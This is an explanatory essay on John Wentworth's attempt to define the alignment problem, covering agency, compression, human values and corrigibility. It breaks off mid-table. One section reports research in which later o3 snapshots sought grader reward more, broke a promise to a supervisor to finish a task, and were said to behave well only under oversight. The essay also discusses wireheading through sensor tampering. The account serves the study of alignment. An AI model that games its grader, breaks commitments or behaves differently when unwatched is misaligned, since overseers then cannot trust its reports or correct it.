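# John Wentworth's "What Is The Alignment Problem?" and how to choose research problems in AI alignment

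## Why is it hard to say what the alignment problem is?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to solve a very wide range of problems, including unfamiliar kinds. In January 2025 the independent researcher John Wentworth published "What Is The Alignment Problem?" on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that "the alignment problem" has no single settled meaning, although people in the field use the phrase as if it did, and gives his best attempt at defining it. Wentworth credits his collaborator David Lorell, who did not co-write the essay, with much of the thinking. The forum's curators featured it because they thought it addressed hard conceptual questions fundamental to the field and exposed weaknesses in the abstractions used to answer them.

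The alignment problem is easy to state loosely but hard to state in detail. People would like a future AGI to share human values, or at least, as an earlier target, to be corrigible, which means roughly that it is disposed to stay correctable and not to deceive or obstruct the people it works for. It is easy to list things that human values are not, such as whatever people say they want or whatever their choices reveal, but hard to say what they are. Corrigibility is even harder to define.

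In this essay, Wentworth wants only to say what the alignment problem is. He does not discuss why anyone should want to solve it, how it relates to the wider problem of AGI killing everyone, or what exactly would prevent that. His advice on which research to do appears in other posts. He begins with two problems that have nothing to do with AI.

### The hen that should be third

Old MacDonald wants his newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. Suppose we draw a dot for each hen and an arrow from each hen to every hen she pecks. If following the arrows never leads back to the same hen, MacDonald can line the hens up so that each one pecks only those below her, and "third" means third in that line. If hen A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A, no such line exists. With enough of these loops, MacDonald's wish stops making sense, however clearly he expresses it.

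Five hens are enough to show this. Suppose that in every pair, one hen pecks the other. The five hens form ten groups of three, and each group is either a loop or has a top hen that pecks the other two. A hen that pecks *w* others is the top hen in *w*(*w*−1)/2 groups, so the number of loops is 10 minus the sum of *w*(*w*−1)/2 over the five hens.

| Flockmates each hen pecks | Sum of *w*(*w*−1)/2 | Loops | Third place |
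|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6+3+1+0+0 = 10 | 0 | Clear |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3+3+1+0+0 = 7 | 3 | Depends on who pecks whom |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1+1+1+1+1 = 5 | 5 | None |

The middle row includes two very different flocks. The first follows a perfect order A, B, C, D, E, except that the lowest hen, E, pecks the highest, A. That single upset produces all three loops, and C is still third by any sensible reading. The second flock follows the same order, except that C pecks A and E pecks C. It has the same tallies and the same number of loops as the first, but every line-up of this flock has at least two upsets, and each of the five hens comes third in some line-up with exactly two. MacDonald's goal is therefore barely defined for the second flock, though a count of pecks would not show it.

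Whether real hens form a pecking order is a matter of fact. Masure and Allee (1934), in *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*, repeated observations that the Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe had published in 1922. They watched 13 young hens for 60 days and found a linear ranking except for a loop among the birds ranked eighth to tenth, the only loop in 286 groups of three. Third place was clear, since the bird in it pecked ten others and gave way to two.

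Masure and Allee's 11 young cockerels were less orderly than the hens, with six loops in their ranking. Two pairs did not settle which bird gave way in 70 days, and the observers never found out which did in another pair. The top three cockerels formed a loop, so a farmer could not have said which was third. One of the three then hurt an eye in a fight, spent two weeks in another pen, and came back at the bottom of the ranking. Pigeons hardly had fixed ranks. Among seven females, the dominant bird changed at least once in 11 of the 21 pairs.

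### Two bins and two clusters

The other toy problem is an old one that Wentworth borrows. A factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for "bleggs", which are blue and egg-shaped, and one for "rubes", which are red cubes. The worker soon notices that bleggs are also furry, slightly soft and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. There are exceptions, such as a purple blegg or a furry rube, but if someone plotted every object by its properties, the points would fall into two clusters. This makes the job easy to state, because the worker only has to work out which cluster an object belongs to and put it in the matching bin.

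If the points formed a single cloud, the worker could still sort by a cutoff, such as a certain shade of purple. Wentworth calls such a cutoff arbitrary because it doesn't help predict properties that nobody has checked yet. If there were two real clusters, an object's colour and shape would be a good guide to those properties. The line between hot and cold is arbitrary in the same way, since temperature is a good scale but hot things and cold things are not two kinds of thing.

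Wentworth concludes from these examples that most goals make sense only if certain patterns hold in the environment, and the rest of his argument depends on this thesis. A pattern is a regularity that exists at least roughly in the world, such as the absence of pecking loops. A goal of this kind refers to the pattern, and most of the work of stating the goal precisely is spelling out the pattern.

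For alignment, the relevant patterns concern what AGIs would be like and how human minds work, and nobody understands either as well as zoologists understand hens. On Wentworth's account, a researcher therefore has to commit to guesses about the facts just to state the problem, instead of defining the problem first and then investigating the world, as is usual. These include guesses about what makes something an agent with a goal and what in a person's head deserves the name "values". If a guess is wrong, the researcher may have no well-defined problem at all.

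### When the pattern is missing

Wentworth expects a sizeable minority of readers to get stuck on that possibility, and he addresses it in a section that he tells everyone else to skip. He thinks it matters less than it seems to, partly because patterns need only hold approximately. A few objects midway between blegg and rube are not a problem, and neither is an occasional pecking loop. He is right, but the example of the five hens shows that it matters where the exceptions fall as well as how many there are. A single loop among the top three hens means that no hen is third, whereas a loop among the eighth, ninth and tenth doesn't affect third place.

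Wentworth also rejects the idea that a good lower-level description rules out a higher-level pattern. Physicists can model a gas molecule by molecule, and the gas still has a temperature. He has in mind researchers who explain minds in terms of "shards", small drives that particular situations set off, and who often resist talk of an agent's overall goals. He argues that explaining minds successfully in terms of shards would not show that they lack higher-level patterns. Someone would still have to show that such patterns exist. Temperature is a useful description of a gas because gases settle into thermal equilibrium, and researchers would need to establish a comparable fact about minds.

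If a pattern fails, MacDonald can make it part of the goal and try to get his hens to form a pecking order, or he can ask why he wanted the new hen to be third and pursue that purpose another way. Both options apply to AI, though not equally well. Developers have some control over how an AI works, so they might build one that fits the concepts they need, but they cannot rebuild human minds to fit a definition of values. To return to the original purpose, they would need to know why they wanted alignment, a subject Wentworth set aside at the start.

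### Do old patterns survive new theories?

His remaining reason not to worry is what he calls the Generalized Correspondence Principle. General relativity had to agree with Newton's mechanics wherever Newton's mechanics worked. Similarly, Wentworth says, if a pattern has held over some range of cases, later data cannot change the fact that it held there, and the pattern will typically extend in some form to the new cases. If a gold doughnut (a "gonut") comes down the conveyor belt, the sorter has to add a third cluster, but the first two stay the same.

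One commenter accepted a trivial version of this but rejected anything stronger. If all we know about a world's laws is that a computer could calculate them, the commenter wrote, nothing guarantees that a new theory will recover the old one's concepts. The commenter called this a negative result, but the source is a discussion under *Egan's Theorem*, an earlier post in which Wentworth asked whether anyone could prove the principle. A respondent there said that with some effort one could construct perverse Turing machines (idealized general-purpose computers) that break any simple mapping between theories. The respondent sketched a class of counterexamples but did not write out a proof, and admitted that the question was hard to formalize in the right spirit.

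Wentworth answered that Turing machines were a bad model for the question because they hide the internal structure it concerns. He wanted a result along these lines. If one model compresses a terabyte of data to a gigabyte and another compresses it to half a gigabyte, then either a relationship between the two models can be written down without unpacking the whole terabyte, or the models have caught different patterns and a third model could combine them and do better than both. He conceded that he did not know what "relationship" should mean here. Another reader doubted the post's leading example, since physicists still argue over how classical behaviour emerges from quantum mechanics, but accepted its examples from relativity.

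In the comments on the 2025 essay, the commenter got a different answer. Predicting a world whose laws are merely computable, with no symmetries, conservation laws or other regularities, would take about as much computation as the world itself does. A brain would have to be nearly as large as its surroundings, and life could never begin. Since living things exist, according to the reply, nobody needs to worry about such worlds. The commenter countered that a small creature might still cope if physics supplied an "oracle", a hypothetical device that solves very hard computational problems in one step. That is a fair point about possible worlds, but it is weak for ours because no such device is known. Still, the reply establishes less than Wentworth needs, because the fact that life requires some regularities doesn't show that "goal" or "human values" names one of them.

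Wentworth's own mathematics supports the same caution. *A Correspondence Theorem* considers two correlated observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Any theory that generates both must include an upstream variable that accounts for the correlation, but this variable may differ between theories. Wentworth asks when all these upstream variables must contain the same core of information. For most probability distributions, no such core exists. It exists exactly when some quantity can be computed from either observation alone and the two observations are independent once that quantity is fixed, in which case the quantity is the core.

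Temperature shows how the condition can be met in practice. A handful of molecules is not enough to tell how hot a gas is, but either of two large samples of the same gas gives its temperature almost exactly. Because the two estimates nearly agree, any later theory that predicts the gas equally well must contain something corresponding to temperature. This argument has a gap, because Wentworth proved the theorem for exact agreement and only assumed that it extends to near agreement.

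*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) deals with approximation directly. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about an environment using different latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers but never observes. It gives conditions under which one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. The guarantee still holds when there are small errors in the conditions, and according to the paper, no weaker conditions would be enough without further assumptions. So the principle holds for concepts that meet these conditions. Whether the concepts in the alignment problem meet them is an open factual question, so the result is not yet a reason to stop doubting that "human values" is a real pattern.

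### Intuition and data

Wentworth writes that rigorous research on the patterns that matter for alignment is sparse and mostly unimpressive, but he thinks it reasonable to go ahead anyway. He returns to the example of pecking orders among hens, which people understood well enough for centuries before anyone measured them. He argues that someone in the 15th century who refused to reason about pecking orders for lack of peer-reviewed research would have moved further from the truth. Wentworth trusts the intuitions behind today's models of agency and values more than the models themselves, though he adds in a footnote that this does not make the intuitions correct.

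Wentworth offers no evidence about the 15th century, and the history raises some doubt about his claim. According to *The Chicken-hearted Origins of the 'Pecking Order'* (El-Hai, 2016), hardly anyone had paid attention to the social habits of chickens before Schjelderup-Ebbe, who looked for earlier research on their hierarchies and found none. This does not refute Wentworth, because farmers may have known plenty that they never wrote down. Schjelderup-Ebbe began tending the hens at his parents' summer house when he was six. He gave them names, and at ten he was filling a notebook with diagrams of who ranked above whom. This supports Wentworth's point, since a child with no scientific training got the pattern right, but he did so by watching the same birds for years.

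A critic in the comments objected that people had abundant data about hens, and that inherited know-how is reliable only when feedback corrects it, usually quickly. Alignment does not yet offer such feedback, the critic argued, so intuitions about it can go badly wrong very fast. The critic also thought the situation was improving and credited Wentworth with seeking feedback in his own research.

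The objection is strongest against intuitions about AGI, since nobody had observed an AGI when the essay appeared. It is weaker against intuitions about human values, because everyone has spent a lifetime around people who want things. But this experience doesn't provide the correction that the critic asks for. A farmer who is wrong about which hen gives way to another will find out at the next feeding, while someone with a mistaken theory of what values are can use it for years because it will keep seeming to fit what people want.

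## What must be true of an AI for it to be aligned or misaligned?

Wentworth builds his definition in three steps, starting with things much simpler than an AI. The first step covers objects that look optimized for something, the second covers agents, which produce such results by acting, and the third covers general intelligence. For each, he states the pattern that must hold before it makes sense to ask whether the thing is aligned, just as a flock must have a pecking order before a hen can be third in it.

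### Things that look optimized

Suppose someone finds a pile of driftwood on a beach and notices that the pieces fit tightly together into a sphere. A random pile would almost never do that, so they suspect that a person or some strange natural process optimized the wood to fit. Wentworth's test for this is compression, which means using a model of data to describe it in fewer bits. He conjectures that the shortest program describing the pile would contain an explicit optimization step, such as an instruction to solve for pieces that form a sphere. If so, it makes sense to ask what the wood looks optimized for. The wood is aligned if fitting into a sphere is something we want from it.

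For example, suppose a thermometer takes a hundred readings in a room, and each could be any of 20 equally likely values. Encoding one reading takes about 4.32 bits (log₂ 20), so encoding all hundred takes about 432 bits. Now suppose a thermostat is holding the room near 20 degrees, so that each reading is either 19 or 20 with equal probability. The readings then take one bit each, or 100 bits in total, plus the bits needed to describe the thermostat model. The model is worth having if its description takes fewer than 332 bits.

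The goal-based model also has to do better than alternative models. If thick walls alone could keep the room at 19 or 20 degrees, a model based on the walls would save just as many bits and would probably be shorter. The readings on their own would then give no reason to talk about a goal.

Wentworth's compression criterion answers the objection that anything can be described as optimized for something. A random heap of wood is perfectly optimized for being exactly that heap, but stating this goal requires listing the position of every piece, so it is no shorter than describing the heap directly. Wentworth uses compression because he thinks it is a good model of how people instinctively compare explanations. When they say that something looks optimized for a purpose, they mean roughly that this explanation compresses it better than any other they have thought of.

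The test doesn't depend on how something came about. Philosophers often ground purpose in biological evolution, but Wentworth warns that it is a mistake to conclude that condoms are ultimately for increasing genetic fitness. It would be the same mistake to assume that an AI pursues whatever its developers trained it to pursue. That assumption would rule out by definition the possibility that training instilled a different goal, which is one of the failures alignment researchers worry about.

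Wentworth admits that the test is incomplete. How well something compresses depends on what information is already available. A book of random numbers can't be compressed on its own, but anyone who has another copy needs almost no bits to describe it. Similarly, someone who has the log of a second thermometer in the room would need almost no extra bits to describe the first one's readings, with or without a thermostat. Wentworth does not know which context to assume in order to match people's judgments about what looks optimized. He also leaves open how much imperfection to allow, since a sphere with a few gaps would still look optimized.

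### Things that act

Wentworth says an AI must have what he calls basic agency to be aligned or misaligned. A system has basic agency if it is well compressed by a model in which it chooses outputs based on inputs so that its surroundings end up looking optimized for one consistent goal. For example, a thermostat switches a heater on and off differently depending on the indoor and outdoor temperatures, but the room ends up at the same temperature. The bacterium *E. coli* swims and tumbles differently depending on where it starts, but ends up near a sugar crystal in the water. Such an agent is aligned if people want the results it tends to produce, so a thermostat is aligned if its target temperature is comfortable for the people in the room.

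Actions provide the evidence that the temperature readings lacked. Suppose a log shows whether the heater was on at each of the hundred readings. The thick-walls model can't predict when the heater is on, so encoding the log takes up to 100 extra bits. With the thermostat model, it takes almost none, because the heater is on whenever the reading is 19. But the simple rule "heater on below 20" shortens the description as much as a goal does. A goal shortens a description most when it replaces a long list of rules for different circumstances, so the test should work better for flexible agents than for thermostats.

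Different goals can still lead to the same behaviour. All winter, a device that keeps a room at 20 degrees looks like one that only stops it from getting colder than that. Goals are hardest to infer from actions that serve almost any goal, such as acquiring money. Wentworth thinks this problem is fairly straightforward to handle with some care, partly because observers can watch an agent in many conditions. If the device also controls a cooler, its behaviour in a heatwave will show which goal it has. He rejects the shortcut of trusting the single shortest program, because several programs are usually almost as short, and people with different starting assumptions will disagree about which one is shortest.

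The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is also unclear. The heater could count as part of the thermostat or as part of the room. One commenter wanted a theory of agency that gives consistent results wherever we draw the boundary, as quantum mechanics does for the boundary between a measuring device and what it measures.

Wentworth considers the form of a goal a particularly central open question. He thinks goals are typically about latent variables rather than direct observations. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat's sensor, the room goes cold while the reading stays at 20. Whether the thermostat has achieved its goal depends on whether the goal is about the room's temperature or the reading.

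### General intelligence

Wentworth usually uses "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of aligning general intelligence. "Aligned" means the same as it does for a thermostat, but the pattern is more demanding because the agent must also be able to solve a very wide range of subproblems as they come up, including kinds new to it. His example is a man called Benito, whose job over two years included building a prototype office, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

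Some people answer that humans have no general ability, only a huge stock of special-purpose tricks that they learned by trial and error or copied from each other. Wentworth replies that the world varies in too many ways for trial and error to explain how efficiently people learn, and that researchers already know some general methods for producing such tricks. When a commenter suggested that culture might account for the efficiency, Wentworth accepted that a whole society might be the right thing to study, but said that it would also learn too slowly if it only tried things and spread what worked. His argument shows that people or societies have some general ability, but not how much.

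Wentworth leaves open what makes something a subproblem, and whether a system that behaves like a general agent must contain a model of the world and a way to plan. He often conjectures that it must, but his definition does not depend on that.

### What "as if" descriptions leave out

The commenter aysja thought this approach missed the main point. Aysja agreed that the patterns are real and important, but doubted that a good theory of alignment would describe systems only by how they turn inputs into outputs, "as if" they had goals. Wentworth's account does not identify the concrete signs that make something look optimized. He had listed this as one of several open problems, but aysja considered it "more like the whole problem".

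Aysja also criticized theories that begin with an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that takes every computable world into account, which no real computer could do. Many people treat such ideals as the correct theory of intelligence and real minds as approximations of them. Aysja thinks a theory should start instead with limited resources, because they force a mind to find and exploit abstractions, which is what aysja takes intelligence to be. The criticism also bears on Wentworth's test, because no general method can find the shortest program for a set of data. In practice, though, he compares only the models that people have thought of, which is possible.

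Another commenter used to agree with aysja, because an ideal reasoner has to favour simple hypotheses and only a very unusual kind of search seemed able to do so. The commenter now thinks that many ordinary search methods favour simplicity by default, and suspects that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Someone else doubted that this holds when a trained network meets a new problem. Even if deep learning does approximate Solomonoff induction, that answers only the point about limited resources. Two networks could predict equally well through different internal mechanisms, and predicting what an AI will do in unfamiliar conditions may require knowing which mechanism it uses.

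### Goals stated in different concepts

One reader summarized the essay as saying that a system is aligned to human values if the optimized-looking things it tends to generate are aligned to human values. This summary defines "aligned" in terms of itself, and the reader asked how to translate between the AI's representation of those things and people's representation of their values. Wentworth agreed that the biggest piece missing from his essay was what it means for two goals to be aligned when they belong to different ontologies, the sets of concepts that minds or models use to represent the world.

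This gap is easy to miss in the thermostat example because people understand both of the things they are comparing. The thermostat's goal is a number of degrees, while people want comfort, which also depends on humidity, draughts and clothing. With an AGI, people may not know which of its concepts, if any, corresponds to comfort. Every step of Wentworth's definition ends by comparing a system's goal with what people want, so the definition is unfinished until someone says how to make that comparison. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on latent variables guarantees a translation only for concepts that meet its conditions.

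### Is a language model the kind of thing that can be aligned?

Wentworth applied his definitions to the AI of early 2025 and concluded that a language model is, in general, neither aligned nor misaligned. It models certain parts of the world, and a model of the world has no goal, any more than a map does. Reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 add a fairly general ability to plan and solve problems, but a planner also has no goal until someone gives it one.

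Once someone has given the system a goal and connected the system to the world, through a human user or through sensors and actuators, people can ask whether the goal is good and whether the system's effects match it. Wentworth mentions ChaosGPT, a system whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. That goal was obviously bad, whether or not anything the system did served it. The answers depend on how the system is connected to the world, so the same model can be aligned in one setup and misaligned in another.

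A commenter argued that training leaves a model with biases that might influence its behavior across many uses, especially when its instructions are incomplete, and that it is therefore sensible to ask how aligned the model itself is. Wentworth's own example supports this objection. A person who asks for a lit candle does not add that the house should not burn down, and the model's training is an obvious candidate for filling that gap. Wentworth allowed that a sufficiently advanced planner might work out how it was connected to the world and pursue the same ends in many arrangements, but he did not think this was very relevant yet.

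Later evidence favours the commenter. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that a grader, usually automatic, scores highly. A model that behaves well after this training may be doing what its developers want or what it expects a grader to reward. Its behaviour is the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so Wentworth's problem of underdetermined goals arises here in a real system.

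Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. The more the code followed the grader's supposed preference, the more "reward-seeking" they judged the model to be. They instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

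To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then studied four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots followed the grader more, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others. In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

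| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The task, the tools and the invented documents were the same for both snapshots, so the larger difference must come from the extra training. Comparisons between models also suggest that training matters. On one set of short coding tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader shifted a choice of coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and 2 in Kimi K2.5, both open models. In versions of these models that had learned to cheat on tests for reward, the shifts were 86 and 15 points.

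Wentworth was right that context matters. Højmark and colleagues themselves say that a model may seek reward in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat. But his claim that a language model is in general neither aligned nor misaligned is too strong. People can reasonably ask how aligned a model is across a range of uses without describing how it is connected in each. His exception has also become relevant. In one published transcript, the late snapshot recalled that graders usually check whether its code passes the tests, and then decided to break its promise.

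Researchers disagree about how common reward-seeking is. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the o3 study, wrote that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently. He added that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight but would misbehave once they expected graders to be absent or easy to fool. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Varied training may encourage reward-seeking because working out what earns reward helps on every task, unlike a habit that suits only one. A toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this idea, though it remains a hypothesis about real systems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures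 make a trait more common.

Desirable traits can persist across uses too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated an OpenAI result by rewarding a small open model for traits such as truthfulness. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training, and the model behaved better when prompts pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried.

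The o3 study partly supports both Wentworth and aysja. The researchers used only the models' behaviour, as Wentworth's definitions do, to tell two goals apart. But they first had to change what the models believed, because watching them at work would not have been enough. They also report that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

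The study also had to assume an answer to the question about ontologies, because its method works only if the model's concepts of "user", "developer" and "grader" match the ones in the documents. Højmark and colleagues think they do, since representing the parties that talk to it, train it and score it is very useful for any capable model. That argument is harder to apply to "human values", because people have not settled what the term refers to.

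## What must be true of people for "human values" to be a target?

Wentworth considers one person at a time and defines that person's values through a theory of how the mind works. If the theory is badly wrong, he writes, it probably makes no sense to talk about human values, at least as he uses the phrase.

The theory has to account for three facts. First, pleasure and discomfort train people's values over a lifetime, roughly as reward trains an AI in reinforcement learning. Second, people mostly don't hijack their own reward. Most of them avoid heroin on principle, whereas someone who simply sought reward would take it. Third, people come to value things that did not exist when the human brain evolved, such as sports cars, which would not interest someone born with a fixed list of values. Wentworth knows of only one kind of model that fits all three facts. He calls it Value Reinforcement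 Learning, a name he takes from the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter.

### Learning what counts as winning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) were designing an AI, not describing people. They wanted to prevent wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by tampering with its reward signal. A moderately clever chess program that seeks reward will try to win, but a very clever one will alter its sensor to always report a win.

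In their model, a judge looks at the state of the world, *s*, and awards it *u*(*s*) points, where *u* is the true standard of success. The program receives only a sensor reading, which matches the judge's points unless the program has tampered with the sensor. The program assigns a probability to each of several candidate standards and uses the reading as evidence to update those probabilities. It then picks the action whose outcome it expects to score highest under the updated probabilities.

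This alone does not stop the tampering. Suppose the program can either lose or reach a neutral position worth 0 points. It is two-thirds sure that a loss is worth −1 and one-third sure that a loss is worth +1, so it expects a loss to be worth −1/3 on average and should choose the neutral position. But it could also lose on purpose with the sensor jammed at +1. A reading of +1 fits only the standard on which losing is good, so the program would become certain of that standard and count the loss as +1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does.

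Everitt and Hutter therefore add a constraint. The program may take an action only if the readings it predicts agree with what its beliefs about the true standard imply. With the sensor jammed, the program expects a reading of +1 with certainty, but its beliefs give a loss only a one-third chance of earning +1, so the constraint rules the action out. Similarly, they say, deciding to open the fridge should not change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. Their proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they left open how to choose its starting beliefs reliably.

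### Reward as evidence about values

Wentworth and Lorell apply the idea to people in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They point out that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it. Someone who says this had a mistaken belief about their own values. They propose that reward is the evidence people use to correct such beliefs.

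In their example, someone tries escamoles, enjoys the taste and rates the dish highly. The diner then learns that escamoles are ant larvae and lowers the rating after feeling disgust, which is a negative reward. When the diner learns that the dish is healthy, the rating rises again without any new reward, because the diner already values health. Finally, the diner reflects that people automatically recoil from eating insects, whatever they value. This makes the disgust weaker evidence about the diner's values, so the rating rises further.

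The reward here is the signal of enjoyment or disgust. The diner also has a model of the reward and its causes, one of which is the automatic aversion to insects. Values are another cause in the model, and the diner infers them but never observes them. As Wentworth told a commenter, learning brings the model as a whole closer to the reward, but the values in it need not match the reward, because other causes in the model can account for some signals.

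He explains heroin in this way, and invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Someone has felt a heroin rush and thinks "I value this" and "my reward signal is compromised" are equally likely. The idea of taking heroin would also feel rewarding with probability 0.9 if they value it, and with probability 0.1 if the drug has merely compromised the signal. They imagine taking it, and the idea does not feel rewarding. The probability of "I value this" falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 0.1.

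In this version, the person relies on a model of how the signal can go wrong, with no constraint on actions. Everitt and Hutter considered building such a model into an AI and thought it would probably solve wireheading, but feared that designers could not specify it in most settings. Wentworth and Lorell think people have one through ordinary knowledge. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), they compare a drug rush to a television screen that turns half blue. Viewers attribute the blue to a fault in the set because they know how televisions break.

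Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objected that this gives people too much credit. Some users say they love heroin. The idea of taking it feels rewarding to them, so the same numbers give a 0.9 probability that they value it. Others may dislike the idea for social reasons and only then decide that the drug is hacking their reward. If their friends' disapproval would make the idea unappealing whether or not they valued heroin, the probability that it feels rewarding is 0.1 in both cases, and they should stay at even odds on whether they value it. So the inference works only if people can tell which of their feelings about themselves come from their values, which is much of what the theory was supposed to explain.

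### Values or desires?

In the comments on Wentworth's 2025 essay, Byrnes mainly objected that the theory describes desires rather than values. People desire to scratch an itchy nose, he wrote, but would hardly call it one of their values. Wentworth replied that desires tend to concern immediate rewards, while values lie further back among the causes of rewards. He also thought that scratching was a value, though a small one, and that an AI aligned with him should make sure his nose got scratched, all else being equal.

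Byrnes said he would be just as happy if the AI stopped his nose from itching. But if he really wanted children, he would not accept an AI that removed that wish. This is a better test than everyday usage because it shows a mistake an AI could make, which is to treat every want like an itch and satisfy people by changing what they want.

His other example was someone who stays in bed past the alarm and will probably have to walk to work in cold rain. If asked, the person would say this doesn't accord with their values, but they are doing it anyway. Byrnes proposed that people value something when both the thing and the idea of themselves doing it motivate them. Another commenter saw only a conflict between two values, comfort and punctuality, and warned that people give flattering answers about themselves. Byrnes pointed out that "I don't always act in accordance with my values" is not a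 contradiction.

Wentworth agreed that thoughts about oneself are central to values, but argued that his theory already covers them because people's models of the world include themselves. Staying in bed and the idea of oneself staying in bed can therefore produce different rewards, and when they do, that is a reason to doubt the reward signal. The two positions are close, but Byrnes makes the feeling about oneself part of the definition of values, while Wentworth treats it as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh.

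The dispute resumed in November 2025, when Wentworth suggested in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that people can find their values by noticing how "yummy" something feels when they imagine it. One reader considers helping sick friends a value but finds the thought of driving over with their groceries just annoying. That month Wentworth called Byrnes's arguments "pretty compelling" and described "human values" as a placeholder for something he could not yet define. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* (2025) recommends dropping the term and naming the preferences in question, but this assumes the term refers only to a list of preferences. The philosopher Aronowitz also argues, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), that neither reward nor the expected value of actions fully captures a person's values.

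### What makes people act

Byrnes then asked which part of the theory decides what a person does. In his model, the brain learns to predict how rewarding a plan will be, and people act on the prediction. He places the predictor in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and the model of the world in the cortex. He thinks his model is consistent with people not wanting heroin, so he disputes Wentworth's claim that only one kind of model fits the facts. But in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he warns that, in a brain-like AGI, such learning tends to fit the reward too closely and exploit errors in it.

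Wentworth had assumed that people's estimates of their own values drive their actions. He tentatively gave up this assumption after conceding that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, which would be impossible if those estimates were in control. He also had no firm answer to how the brain picks out one inferred quantity as "values", though he guessed that some of the structure is innate.

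The concession creates a problem for the rest of his definition. Wentworth identifies the goal of a thermostat or an AI from what its actions bring about. If something other than values drives human action, applying the same method to a person would identify that other thing. An AI could then be aligned with what people do but not with what they value.

### Mistaken values or changed ones

One commenter saw no need for hidden values. The commenter suggested that if all learning in a brain stopped, its behaviour would still tend to push its surroundings towards certain states, and those states are its values at that moment. The values change when learning resumes. Wentworth answered that he would call these a person's current estimate of their values. He predicts that most changes are corrections, so that "I thought I valued X but realized I didn't" is typical and "I used to value X but now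 I don't" is unusual. This prediction doesn't follow from the commenter's view, under which reward could change values in almost any way.

People rarely distinguish a change in their values from a change in their beliefs about their values, so asking them would not settle which occurred. Wentworth and Lorell instead ask whether a single set of values compresses the whole history of rewards as well as two sets would. Suppose a lawyer quits after ten years. If the work bored her from the first week, her belief about her values was wrong. If she enjoyed it for five years and then stopped, her values may have changed, as Wentworth and Lorell think they do with age or pregnancy. A commenter mentioned rats that find salt unpleasant until they are deprived of it. Valuing a steady level of salt in the body explains both reactions, so the rats' values need not have changed.

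Wentworth's remarks on heroin show how hard the criterion is to apply. He and Lorell treat a drug rush as a corrupted signal, but in the 2025 discussion he wrote that drugs can overwrite people's values. Both may be true if one dose corrupts the signal and long use changes what the person values, but then the theory needs a way to distinguish the two. Upbringing raises the same problem in a milder form. One reader imagined a child with hard-working friends who learns to feel good about dutiful work, but who might have learned to love puzzles in another family.

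### Conflicts within and between people

Metapreferences are preferences about which preferences to have. Wentworth regards consulting them as a last resort when someone's wants conflict, because he thinks most apparent conflicts come from mistaken estimates. A critic replied that metapreferences get too little attention, arguing that friendship and love are open-ended and that people partly decide what these involve as they go along. If so, there may be no settled fact to estimate wrongly.

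Wentworth also ignores how to combine the values of many people, which he thinks gets far more attention than it deserves. One reader expected this to be the hardest problem, since a model of one person can be checked against that person, but a model of humanity has nothing similar to be checked against. Wentworth answered that the relevant kinds of approximation are mathematical and probably the same for everyone. This answer addresses how accurately to describe each person's values, but not how much weight to give each person. Another reader asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals. Wentworth said that the sadist might have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends, and that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. An AI that serves both the sadist and the neighbours would still need a rule for combining their values.

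### Three accounts of corrigibility

Because human values are hard to define, Wentworth also considers corrigibility as an earlier target. He compares three accounts of it, each of which assumes a different pattern: one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and one that Wentworth developed with Lorell.

| Account | Pattern that must hold | How to look for it |
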